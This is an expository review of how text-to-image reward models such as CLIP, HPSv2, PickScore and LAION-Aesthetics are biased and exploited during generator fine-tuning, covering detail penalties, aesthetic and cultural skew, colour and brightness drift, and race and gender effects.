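Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP also undervalue detail that people like but the prompt doesn't mention. By their account, a plain picture of a cat on a sofa will typically outscore one that adds a patterned rug and evening light.

Their explanation starts with how CLIP learned to match captions to images. A caption covers only part of what an image shows. Ba and colleagues split the information in an image, I(v), into the part it shares with the text, I(v;t), and the rest, I(v|t). They then approximate the score as:

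CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √[I(t) × I(v)], where I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)

Suppose a prompt carries 4 units of information. A plain image that shares 3 units with it and adds 3 of its own scores 3/√(4 × 6), or 0.61. A richer image that shares 3.5 units and adds 8.5 scores lower, at 3.5/√(4 × 12), or 0.51, even though it covers more of the prompt. The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP compares two learned vectors rather than computing a ratio of information. Fine-tuning on human choices could also override the effect.

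To test the idea, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, had a language model expand each one, and used recent generators to make a detailed picture from the expanded version. Each prompt then had three pictures: the one a Pick-a-Pic user rejected, the one the user chose, and the new detailed one, which the researchers treated as the best.

| Scorer | Detailed above chosen | Chosen above rejected |
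|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 52.8% | 64.3% |
| ImageReward | 58.0% | 64.6% |
| HPSv2 | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| PickScore | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 77.8% | 50.9% |

CLIP ranked the detailed picture first at a rate close to chance, and ImageReward did only a little better. But HPSv2 and PickScore scored the detailed picture higher more than 70% of the time, so they did not penalise detail in general. The remaining cases count as errors only because Ba and colleagues ranked the detailed picture first by design. Some users might have preferred the simpler picture, especially where the expanded prompt added things they hadn't asked for. Ba and colleagues' replacement scorers put the detailed picture first 100% of the time, a rate that no model of human taste approaches. The detailed pictures also came from newer generators, so a network could reach that rate just by recognising those generators'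 style.

Ba and colleagues made pictures from plain and expanded prompts with a single generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which removes that confusion. The expanded prompts lowered the average score on all five preference and matching models the researchers set out to criticise, but by very different amounts. Where they also tuned the generator on one of these models, the gain in its score helps show how large the drop was.

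| Reward model | Plain prompts | Expanded prompts | Gain from tuning on this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.340 | 0.326 | none (training collapsed) |
| BLIP's matching score | 0.831 | 0.757 | not tested |
| ImageReward | 0.955 | 0.914 | 0.101 |
| HPSv2 | 0.277 | 0.276 | 0.005 |
| PickScore | 22.034 | 22.012 | 0.685 |

The loss is about 40% of the gain from a whole training run for ImageReward, about 3% for PickScore, and one unit in the last reported digit for HPSv2. The evidence that these models penalize detail is therefore good for CLIP and BLIP's matching score, moderate for ImageReward, and weak for HPSv2 and PickScore.

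Based on their explanation, they propose dividing the CLIP similarity by a threshold and capping the result at 1. Once a picture covers the prompt well enough, further detail then doesn't lower this score. A second network scores how good the picture looks, without using the prompt.

### The taste of the LAION-Aesthetics predictor

LAION-Aesthetics scores images without using the prompt, so an auditor can run it on any picture. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran it on about 330,000 artworks, examined the scores it had given to 1.2 billion web images, and traced the sources of its training ratings.

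The ratings used to train the predictor came from three collections. About 60% of the images are photographs from AVA, which researchers scraped from an English-language photography contest site that opened in 2002. These photographs have about 210 votes each. Another 34% come from Simulacra, a set of generated pictures that 294 AI enthusiasts rated through a chat bot. The 50 most active raters gave 87% of the ratings, and most pictures have only one rating. The last 6% are logos and other images with lettering, which 18 volunteers rated. The figure of 176,000 ratings usually quoted for the predictor matches the number in Simulacra alone.

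Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone. He chose its simple design "just from visual inspection" and relied on his own taste in giving each collection the same weight. The collections measure slightly different things, because contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, while the other raters said how much they liked a picture. AVA's creators had found that photographs entered under themes such as fear received lower votes, so the predictor may have learned to mark down frightening subjects even when they are well photographed. They had also found that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, and training on each picture's average vote discards that disagreement.

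Taylor and colleagues set 6.5 as the threshold for a high score because researchers often fine-tune generators on images that score above it. Only 177 of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York reached it. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs and four other works.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
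|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as an "imperial gaze" that ranks art by white Western taste. The table shows a preference for flat, realistic pictures more clearly than a preference for Western ones. European sculpture and decorative arts score almost the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art scores lowest of all. Photographs of objects seem to score badly wherever the objects come from, as Taylor and colleagues partly acknowledge. A fair test of cultural bias would compare only paintings. Whatever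 the cause, filtering a training set at 6.5 would remove every Islamic work in the museum's collection.

The preference for realism is clear in the scores for WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly Western and modern works. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works scoring 6.5 or above. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of the 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter who specialised in city streets, 208 scored 6.5 or above, compared with one of Picasso's 762 and none of Dalí's 479. Ma and colleagues reported a related bias, a strong preference for oil painting, when they used the open predictor to sort photographs for HPSv3. They retrained it on 20,000 images of their own.

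For the web images, Taylor and colleagues compared how often certain words appear in the captions of high-scoring pictures and of the whole set. Among pictures that score 6.5 or higher, captions that mention women, Hindus, Buddhists or Christians are over-represented, while captions that mention men, Jews, Muslims or LGBTQ+ people are under-represented. Among the captions of these roughly 625,000 pictures, 15,706 contain "woman" or "women", 102 contain "gay", and none contains "non-binary". The predictor receives only the picture, so these figures describe the kinds of pictures that accompany the words. Captions that mention a group could be rare among high-scoring pictures because they often accompany news photographs or posters, for example.

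The audit shows that the reward model's scores are skewed, but it can't determine what kind of skew this is because no one judged which pictures should score higher. Bias inherited from the training data is the more likely explanation for the skew toward realism, since most of the training images were contest photographs.

### The same picture with different words

Most reward models take the prompt as input, so rewording the prompt can change the score of an unchanged image. In a CLIP-based model, the score is proportional to the dot product of an image vector and a text vector, so the text vector in effect determines which image features count. Rewording matters for training only if it changes the differences between images' scores, because an equal shift in all the scores cancels out.

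Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, use this property to steer a reward without retraining it. They score each picture twice, once with a phrase for something they want at the front of the prompt, such as "Realistic photo", and once with a phrase for something they don't want, such as "CG Render". The reward is the first score minus the second:

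reward = image vector · (text vector with wanted phrase − text vector with unwanted phrase)

If a reddish tint adds 0.02 to a picture's score under both phrases, subtracting one score from the other removes that effect. A bias that differs between the two phrases remains, so if the model associates realism with dull light, the new reward will favour dull light.

The subtraction also gives a rough measure of realism. After one reinforcement-learning method tuned the open generator FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1, the measure fell from 0.463 to 0.414, and the share of pictures that people rated excellent for realism fell from 8.2% to 5.3%. After tuning with ReFL, that share fell almost as far, to 5.5%, but the measure rose slightly, to 0.470.

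A word seems to steer the reward better the more often it appeared in the reward model's training prompts. "Painting" was the most frequent word in the HPSv2 data and worked best. "Cyberpunk" was rare, and training with it left grid-like artefacts. Shen and colleagues got better results from rare words by combining them with common ones, such as "Renaissance-style" with "oil painting". They judged the words by the images that tuned generators produced rather than by reward scores on fixed images, so part of the difference may come from what the generators could draw.

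Preference datasets differ a good deal in the words they contain. Wu and colleagues found the name of the art site ArtStation in 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large collection of user prompts, and the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski in about 15%. Some prompts contradicted themselves by asking for both a Renaissance oil painting and hyperrealism, which makes it hard for a rater to judge how well an image matches the prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as a clear sentence with fewer style words. A prompt for the goddess Isis in the style of two named painters became "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." Another prompt asked for the actor Robert Redford as a Star Wars character, but ChatGPT's version left Redford out.

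Raters saw pictures made from the rewritten prompts, so the pairs are consistent. But HPSv2 was trained on fewer of the lists of style words that many users type, so its scores for such prompts are less certain. Xu and colleagues kept users' wording for ImageReward. They selected 10,000 varied DiffusionDB prompts by measuring how similar the prompts were, and had annotators flag problematic ones. Pick-a-Pic also kept its users' prompts, but Wu and colleagues calculate that 35% of its entries use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times, so much of what a reward model learns from it concerns a few requests.

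The prompt may also matter less than its place in the formula suggests. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, LAION-Aesthetics, which ignores the prompt, agreed with raters on 76.8% of HPSv2's test pairs, while plain CLIP, which measures only the match to the prompt, agreed on 65.1%. On ImageReward's test pairs, both agreed with raters about 57% of the time. The gap on HPSv2 fits Wu and colleagues' instructions to raters, which put looks first. It also reflects the test images, which come from generators of very uneven quality, so looks alone often decide the choice.

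### How HPSv3's developers selected raters and labels

Ma and colleagues randomly drew the 20 pairs in their entrance test from 600 that 20 professional artists had judged, with 80% agreement. The pass mark was 16, so someone who generally agrees with the artists 80% of the time would have about a 63% chance of passing, someone who agrees 70% of the time would have a 24% chance, and someone who guesses would almost never pass. The test therefore excludes many careful people whose taste differs from the artists', as well as careless raters.

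The written guideline asked raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, among other things, and warned them not to consider only how well the image matched the text. Ma and colleagues report that raters took an average of 9.6 seconds on one example pair and 5.7 seconds on another, and that the fastest rater answered in under a second. Answering this quickly leaves little time to check details such as the number of fingers. About 89% of the raters were between 18 and 40.

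Ma and colleagues then discarded pairs on which their raters disagreed too much. The paper gives the cut-off as 90% in some places, but the pairs that trained HPSv3 needed a "confidence" above 95%. A pair on which eight of nine raters agreed has a confidence of 98%, so confidence is not simply the share of votes. Ma and colleagues also trained a filtering model on a hand-picked set and used the model to choose which of the older HPSv2 pairs to keep.

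Training only on pairs where raters agree widens the gaps between a reward model's scores. In the earlier example, 60% of people prefer vivid pictures to muted ones. If nine people judge each pair and only unanimous pairs are kept, the vivid picture wins unanimously in about 1% of pairs (0.6⁹) and the muted one in about 0.03% (0.4⁹). Vivid pictures therefore win 97% of the remaining pairs, and the score gap that fits those labels is 3.65 instead of 0.41. Every other score gap also grows ninefold, so the ranking of pictures stays the same, but a developer who leaves the KL penalty unchanged will get a much more extreme generator. The real effect should be smaller for HPSv3, because its rule is looser than unanimity and about 40% of its 1.5 million training pairs came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney without this filter.

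HPSv3 agrees with the labels on 76.9% of its own test pairs. If those pairs passed the 90% cut-off, as the description of the dataset implies, then HPSv3 disagrees with a near-unanimous verdict almost a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues say that ambiguous cases, on which raters struggled to agree, can make the data less accurate. They also list the lack of separate ratings for qualities such as colour and sharpness as a limitation of the dataset.

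*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a more recent reward model, trained on about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard after the developers removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. To make the model rely less on colour, they also randomly change each picture's brightness, contrast and saturation and add noise during training, so that saturation predicts the voter's choice less well. However, the method weakens real preferences as well as misleading cues, because it doesn't distinguish between them.

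### Why an audit cannot predict what a generator will do

An audit can estimate the size of a scoring error on the pictures it includes. Whether a generator learns to exploit the error also depends on how often the base model makes such pictures, how strongly training penalizes departures from the base model, and which pictures the training method can lead the generator to make. During training, the generator also makes pictures that no auditor has scored.

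Ba and colleagues expected from their scoring results that existing reward models would steer strong generators towards sparse pictures. When they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on PickScore, the generator instead added detail but distorted style and colour, and its score on a test of whether objects have the requested colours fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Tuning on ImageReward changed the pictures very little, even though ImageReward had penalised detail more than PickScore had.

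The same bias can also help one generator and harm another. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) examines generators that fill in a missing part of a picture, and reports that PickScore favours dim light, simple composition and muted colours. This bias suited BrushNet, which tends to make vivid pictures, but FLUX.1 Fill, which makes plainer ones, did better with HPSv2.

People who infer what a reward model scores highly from generated images can reach opposite conclusions. Shen and colleagues associate PickScore with purple images, and Ma and colleagues found that repeatedly selecting and refining images by PickScore made them oversaturated, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that PickScore gives muted colours higher scores. The generator, the prompts and the optimisation method probably all contributed to these results.

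## Training experiments that watch several scores at once

Researchers can separate a reward's influence from the generator's by tuning one generator several times on the same prompts, each time with a different reward. During each run they also track scores from held-out reward models, which are not used in the training. If the training reward rises while the held-out scores fall, the generator may have learned to produce a feature that only the training reward scores highly. A fall can also reflect a real trade-off, such as prettier pictures with fewer of the requested objects. If a held-out model shares the training reward's faults, its scores will rise along with the training reward.

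### Early cases

In 2023, Black and colleagues tried to teach a generator to draw the right number of animals. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write the number on the picture instead. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA's descriptions reflected the written number, so the reward rose even though the generator had not become better at drawing the right number of animals.

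A person can spot that fault at a glance. In another experiment, the same researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward with four prompts and also scored the pictures with LAION-Aesthetics. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to drop before the reward model had scored 25,000 images. They considered this significant but not severe over-optimisation. The evidence is weak, because LAION-Aesthetics ignores the prompt and may give four wolves a lower score than one.

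In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on three rewards, first separately and then together. The rewards were ImageReward, an object detector's confidence that the requested objects were present, and the evenness of skin tones across a batch of portraits. Skin-tone imbalance in the table ranges from 0, when four categories of skin tone are equally common, to 0.87, when everyone falls into the same one.

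| Training reward | ImageReward | Object detection | Skin-tone imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| object detection | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| skin-tone evenness | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| all three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Tuning on ImageReward alone made skin tones less varied. This may be because ImageReward favours some skin tones, or because preference training tends to make pictures more alike in general, and these scores can't separate the two causes. Tuning on skin-tone evenness alone lowered both of the other scores. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of comparison into a measure called cross-reward generalisation, which is how well a generator tuned on one reward scores on others.

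### Four rewards on one generator

Hong and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind. They tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a generator with about a billion parameters, by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps. One run used HPS as the reward, another the object detector Grounding DINO, a third the prompt-match scorer ORM, and a fourth HPS and Grounding DINO combined. In every run they tracked all three rewards and five other scorers.

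Each run mostly improved the scores closest to its own reward. In the HPS run, HPS and LAION-Aesthetics rose while the scores for prompt match and correct objects fell. In the Grounding DINO and ORM runs, each run's own reward rose while HPS, LAION-Aesthetics and the image-quality scorer DeQA fell. The combined run's gains were steadier and more moderate. The HPS run was the least stable, and its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200.

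PickScore didn't rise consistently in any run. It predicts human preference, as HPS does, so it should have risen if the HPS run had produced pictures that people generally prefer. But PickScore may be too insensitive for this test. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that PickScore's scores varied very little during reinforcement learning, which suggests that it doesn't distinguish well between a capable generator's pictures. GRPO's scaling of the scores would magnify those small differences. *AutoRubric-T2I* also reports that pictures became visibly worse during training with reward models that give a single score, even as that score rose.

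The HPS run produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, often to the point of oversaturation, and the combined run's pictures were still saturated and unrealistic. The Grounding DINO and ORM runs produced plain scenes built around the requested objects. A plain background probably makes an object easier to detect, and neither reward measures how interesting the setting is. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* describes a similar pattern in diffusion models. Tuning on the object test GenEval led to missing or simplified backgrounds and repeated structures, sometimes very early in training. Preference rewards led to recurring styles and colours instead. Hacking was typically more severe with rewards like GenEval in that paper, whereas the HPS run was the first to collapse in Hong and colleagues' experiment.

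All four runs produced structural artefacts. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, limbs appeared twice, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong and colleagues call this a blind spot shared by all the rewards, which fits their finding that existing reward models often fail to score a clean picture higher than a defective one.

It is less clear that training caused the artefacts. A score that Hong and colleagues built to detect them showed no meaningful improvement in any of the four runs, so training failed to remove the artefacts, but this doesn't show that it added them. They also tested the generators on EvalAlign, which uses a fine-tuned vision-language model to grade how faithfully objects are drawn. The base model scored 0.764, and the four tuned versions scored between 0.756 and 0.784. Most of the artefacts were therefore probably already present in the base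 model, which would mean they are not residual errors. The oversaturation is a better candidate because it appeared only in the two runs that used HPS.

### Adding a reward for clean pictures

To make up for the blind spot, Hong and colleagues added a second reward, ArtifactReward, to each run. It is the detector from their test of clean and defective pictures, in which the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers whether a picture contains artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

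reward = P(no) / [P(no) + P(yes)]

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

The model's weights stayed fixed while a program tuned the wording of the question. The program started from a single line, collected the pictures the model misjudged, had a language model propose new wordings based on those mistakes, and kept the wordings that best separated clean pictures from defective ones. One example of the final wording is an instruction to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic or surreal effects.

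They then tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce an image of mooncakes. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, grades the images.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.355 | – | 0.379 | – |
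| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.612 | 0.547 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.507 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.506 | 0.510 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.596 | 0.521 |

ArtifactReward improved realism in every run. It raised the four EvalAlign scores by 0.09 to 0.17, far more than the original rewards had changed them. But these tests resemble the new reward, because Qwen is asked about anything that could make a picture less realistic, and the benchmarks use other AI models to judge much the same thing. Ratings by people would be more convincing.

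Aesthetic scores fell in the two runs that used HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o, the judge, also rates saturated pictures higher on aesthetics, and part of the HPS run's large aesthetic gain over the base model reflects a bias that GPT-4o shares with HPS.

### A faulty reward can still improve a generator

The HPS-trained generator scored higher than its base model on every WISE measure, even without ArtifactReward. Realism rose from 0.355 to 0.452, and consistency with the prompt rose from 0.242 to 0.296. A generator can thus pick up a residual error, such as oversaturated colour, and still be better overall than before training. This can be true even if some of the tracked scores fall. In the same run, the prompt-match scores fell while GPT-4o's marks for consistency rose.

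The improvement didn't carry over to Janus-Pro-7B, a larger version of the generator.

| WISE measure | 1B base | 1B after HPS | 7B base | 7B after HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.434 | 0.416 |
| Realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.547 | 0.475 |
| Aesthetics | 0.379 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.653 |

HPS training made the larger generator's pictures more attractive to the judge but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. On a second benchmark, which used two fine-tuned models as judges, perceived quality also rose for the smaller generator (0.406 to 0.424) and fell very slightly for the larger one (0.439 to 0.436). The larger generator probably had fewer crude faults for the reward to correct, while the reward pushed it towards vivid colour as before. Adding ArtifactReward raised the larger generator's realism from 0.475 to 0.661, well above the base model's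 0.547, so training on HPS did not have to reduce realism.

### Brightness, composition and colour

*Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) and its extension, *Follow-Your-Preference++*, compare nine reward models on inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. They use two generators, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill. For each prompt and masked picture, the generator produced 16 candidates and a reward model scored them. The highest and lowest scorers became a preference pair for DPO. The main comparison kept the training settings fixed, so runs on the same generator differed only in the reward model.

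The researchers tracked the results with the reward models themselves and with GPT-4 as a judge. On 500 pairs of inpainted pictures, GPT-4 agreed with human volunteers 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore.

When the researchers trained on HPSv2's choices with more candidates per prompt or more training pairs, the pictures' scores rose on HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetics, but the scores GPT-4 gave them fell clearly in the later stages. Anyone tracking only the four reward models would have concluded that the extra data helped. The researchers suspect that these models share biases. If so, tracking more such models gives little extra protection.

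To find out what had changed in the pictures, they had GPT-4 grade the results for brightness, composition and colour.

| Generator | Reward model | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

They conclude that HPSv2 favours bright light, busy compositions and vivid colours, and that PickScore favours the opposite. A second judge, Qwen3-VL, ranked the two reward models the same way on every measure but found smaller differences. On BrushNet, for example, the gap in colour was 3.0 points rather than 10.6. The differences on FLUX.1 Fill were small with both judges.

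The grades compare the two tuned versions with each other, not with the base model, so PickScore's pictures might be dim only next to HPSv2's. There is some evidence of a real shift in BrushNet, whose average HPSv2 score fell from 27.51 to 27.32 after training on PickScore's choices but was 27.50 after training on random pairs. FLUX.1 Fill's score rose slightly after training on PickScore's choices, from 27.48 to 27.53, so the drop doesn't happen with every generator.

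Of these findings, the best supported is that training with HPSv2 pushes images towards vivid colour. Hong and colleagues saw this when they used HPS and reinforcement learning to train a generator that builds pictures from tokens, and the inpainting researchers saw it when they trained a diffusion model with DPO. Shen and colleagues, who tuned a flow model, also link HPSv2 to reddish tones.

### Did the bias come from the training data?

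*Follow-Your-Preference++* looks for the cause in the two reward models' training data. The researchers drew 1,000 preference pairs from each dataset and had GPT-4 grade the chosen and rejected pictures. The table gives the average grade of the chosen pictures minus the average grade of the rejected ones.

| Dataset | Reward model trained on it | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
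| HPDv2 | HPSv2 | +1.41 | +3.65 | +4.07 |
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | +0.01 | +0.25 | −0.19 |

The HPDv2 result fits HPSv2's behaviour. If HPDv2's raters tended to choose brighter, busier and more colourful pictures, HPSv2 could have inherited that bias by learning to score those features highly. The Pick-a-Pic result explains PickScore much less well. Differences this close to zero should produce a reward model whose scores don't depend on brightness or colour. The audit can therefore explain why the two models differ, but not why PickScore scores dim, muted pictures higher.

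The HPDv2 differences may also arise because GPT-4 gives the better-made picture in a pair higher grades for composition and colour, whether or not it is busier or more vivid. Researchers could test the explanation by training a reward model on pairs with similar brightness and colour and checking whether generators tuned on it still produce vivid pictures.

### Do reward models favour detail or penalise it?

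A push towards busy pictures seems to contradict the claim that reward models give detailed pictures lower scores. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail, and Ba and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by scoring fixed images.

Differences between reward models explain part of the conflict. Ba and colleagues had good evidence that CLIP penalises detail but only weak evidence that HPSv2 does, so a generator tuned on HPSv2 could well produce busier images.

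"Detail" can also mean different things. In the inpainting work it mostly means a complex composition, with more objects and ornament. Shen and colleagues are more concerned with realistic texture, such as the small irregularities of skin. A picture can be full of ornament and still have smooth, plastic-looking surfaces. HPSv2 scores a shrunken copy of each picture, and shrinking preserves large ornaments but loses much of the fine texture. So HPSv2 could reward a crowded scene while doing little to improve how the generator draws skin. Both findings could then be true, but nobody has confirmed this explanation by tuning one generator on HPSv2 and having people rate ornament and texture separately.

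ImageReward's results are harder to explain because detailed pictures received lower ImageReward scores in Ba and colleagues' test, yet Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues found that tuning a generator on ImageReward with ReFL produced "over-detailed images with high-frequency noise". The noise may happen to raise the score but have little to do with the kind of detail Ba and colleagues tested. Their pictures came from a normal generator, so they would have contained little of this noise.

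### Are gradient methods easier to hack?

Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues hypothesise that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. A gradient can lead directly to changes that people would see as noise, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce only pictures the generator has already made, so the generator must first produce a picture that exploits a weakness in the reward. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also regard reinforcement learning as less prone to over-optimisation but less efficient. Similarly, the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) describes gradient methods as more efficient but at risk of producing high-scoring pictures of lower quality.

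The evidence for the hypothesis came from tuning Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with about 1.5 million user prompts. Human raters preferred the pictures from reinforcement learning to those from the gradient methods DRaFT and ReFL, and ranked ReFL below DRaFT. But ReFL had also raised the ImageReward score much further, from the base model's 0.17 to 1.29, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning. Over-optimisation generally gets worse as training goes on, so ReFL's pictures may have been worse only because it had optimised the reward further.

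DRaFT offers a fairer comparison because its score, 0.82, was almost the same as that of reinforcement learning. Raters still ranked it lower. However, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues had mixed ordinary training on captioned pictures into their reinforcement learning to prevent over-optimisation, but not into DRaFT. When they removed this safeguard from their own method, its pictures became grainier and less realistic, so the safeguard could explain much of the difference in ranking.

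Shen and colleagues later compared both kinds of method on FLUX.1-dev, with HPSv2.1 as the reward. Five annotators rated the pictures for each of 500 prompts.

| Method | Type | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Rated excellent overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | – | 0.289 | 0.678 | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | gradient | 0.298 | 0.656 | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT | gradient | 0.296 | 0.636 | 4.7% | 24 |
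| DanceGRPO | reinforcement learning | 0.297 | 0.585 | 3.7% | 480 |
| Direct-Align | gradient | 0.294 | 0.668 | 3.9% | 16 |
| SRPO | gradient, modified reward | 0.289 | 0.665 | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL, DRaFT and DanceGRPO reached almost the same reward, so differences in how far each method raised it can't explain the results. All three did worse than the base model in the human ratings. DanceGRPO, which uses reinforcement learning, fell between the two gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT, in those ratings and lost the most on GenEval. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that reinforcement learning is safer at equal reward.

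Shen and colleagues blame a different feature of the usual gradient methods. These methods train only the last steps of noise removal, which set texture and colour, because gradients become unstable when they pass through many steps. Their Direct-Align method can train the earlier steps too. With the ordinary reward, it did no better than DRaFT in the human ratings, so training the earlier steps wasn't enough. The large improvement came from SRPO, which combines Direct-Align with their reward built from a wanted and an unwanted phrase. SRPO left the ordinary HPSv2.1 score unchanged from the base model. In this experiment, changing the reward mattered far more than choosing between gradients and reinforcement learning.

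Reward hacking also occurs with reinforcement learning. This method produced the misspelled turtles, with a reward that gave the generator only a score and no gradient, and the saturated pictures in Hong and colleagues' HPS run. Hacking may just take longer to appear. DanceGRPO needed 480 GPU hours to raise the HPSv2.1 score about as much as ReFL did in 16, so with the same computing budget, ReFL's pictures would probably deteriorate first. The difference in speed depends heavily on the set-up. In Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' experiment, on the same hardware, reinforcement learning took 12.1 hours to converge, compared with 8.4 for DRaFT and 6.9 for ReFL.

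## Controlled tests of race, gender and sexualised content

Most of the scores that researchers track during preference training do not measure who appears in a picture. Those scores could all rise while a generator replaced every Black doctor with a White one. Two studies look for such changes. Abdel Magid and colleagues use noise optimisation to raise a reward, check whether the people in the pictures change, and then score matched images of people to find out why. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traces preferences about gender and ethnicity from raters' choices through reward models into tuned video generators.

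### Raising the reward by changing the noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues use ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts a picture's starting noise to raise the reward. They make 100 adjustments per picture and compare the last version with the first.

The tests used three one-step generators, SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and PixArt-α DMD, each of which other developers had trained to imitate a slower generator. The reward models were PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore, CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics. Each has its own weight in the update, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS. These weights don't guarantee that the reward models influence the image equally, so some of the difference between two models' results may come from how strong each one's influence was.

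Optimising a picture for any reward changes it somewhat. To estimate this background change, the researchers added a reward called Incompression, a fixed formula with no training data, so it can't have learned a preference for any group of people. It divides a greyscale copy of the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as the JPEG format does, and measures how much fine detail they contain. If PickScore raised some rate by 19 points and Incompression raised it by 4, about 15 points would be due to what PickScore had learned.

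The paper's main text describes this baseline as a reward for fine detail, but the formula in the supplement rewards the absence of detail. Bare skin is smoother than most clothing, so a reward for smooth pictures might expose more skin without any learned bias. The written results also don't compare the reward models with the baseline. The figures below are therefore changes between the first and last pictures, with no baseline change subtracted.

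### Sexualised pictures of women

Each prompt in this test names one of two genders, and often one of six races and one of 35 everyday activities, such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". There are 504 combinations, including those that omit the race, the activity or both. A classifier from the company Freepik rated each picture for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content on four levels: neutral, low, medium and high. The researchers flagged every picture rated above neutral.

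PickScore had the largest effect, raising the share of flagged pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men across the three generators. (The paper reports these differences as percentages.) The largest increase for any pairing of reward and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α DMD. In the paper's examples, women wear less clothing and take up sexualised poses as the reward rises. ImageReward and LAION-Aesthetics produced a similar gap between women and men on SD-Turbo.

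Nudity classifiers are themselves biased against women. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three of them, not including Freepik's, on ordinary photographs of people. The worst wrongly flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. Another, which comes with Stable Diffusion, wrongly flagged 5.5% of the pictures of women and 4.1% of those of men. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) reports that two of three classifiers wrongly flagged artworks showing women more often than those showing men.

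Subtracting the first picture's result from the last would remove a constant rate of false alarms. The difference could still include false alarms if the optimisation made harmless changes, such as a larger face or bare arms, that trigger the classifier more easily for women. This is a real possibility, since Leu and colleagues found that all three of their classifiers sometimes reacted to women's faces.

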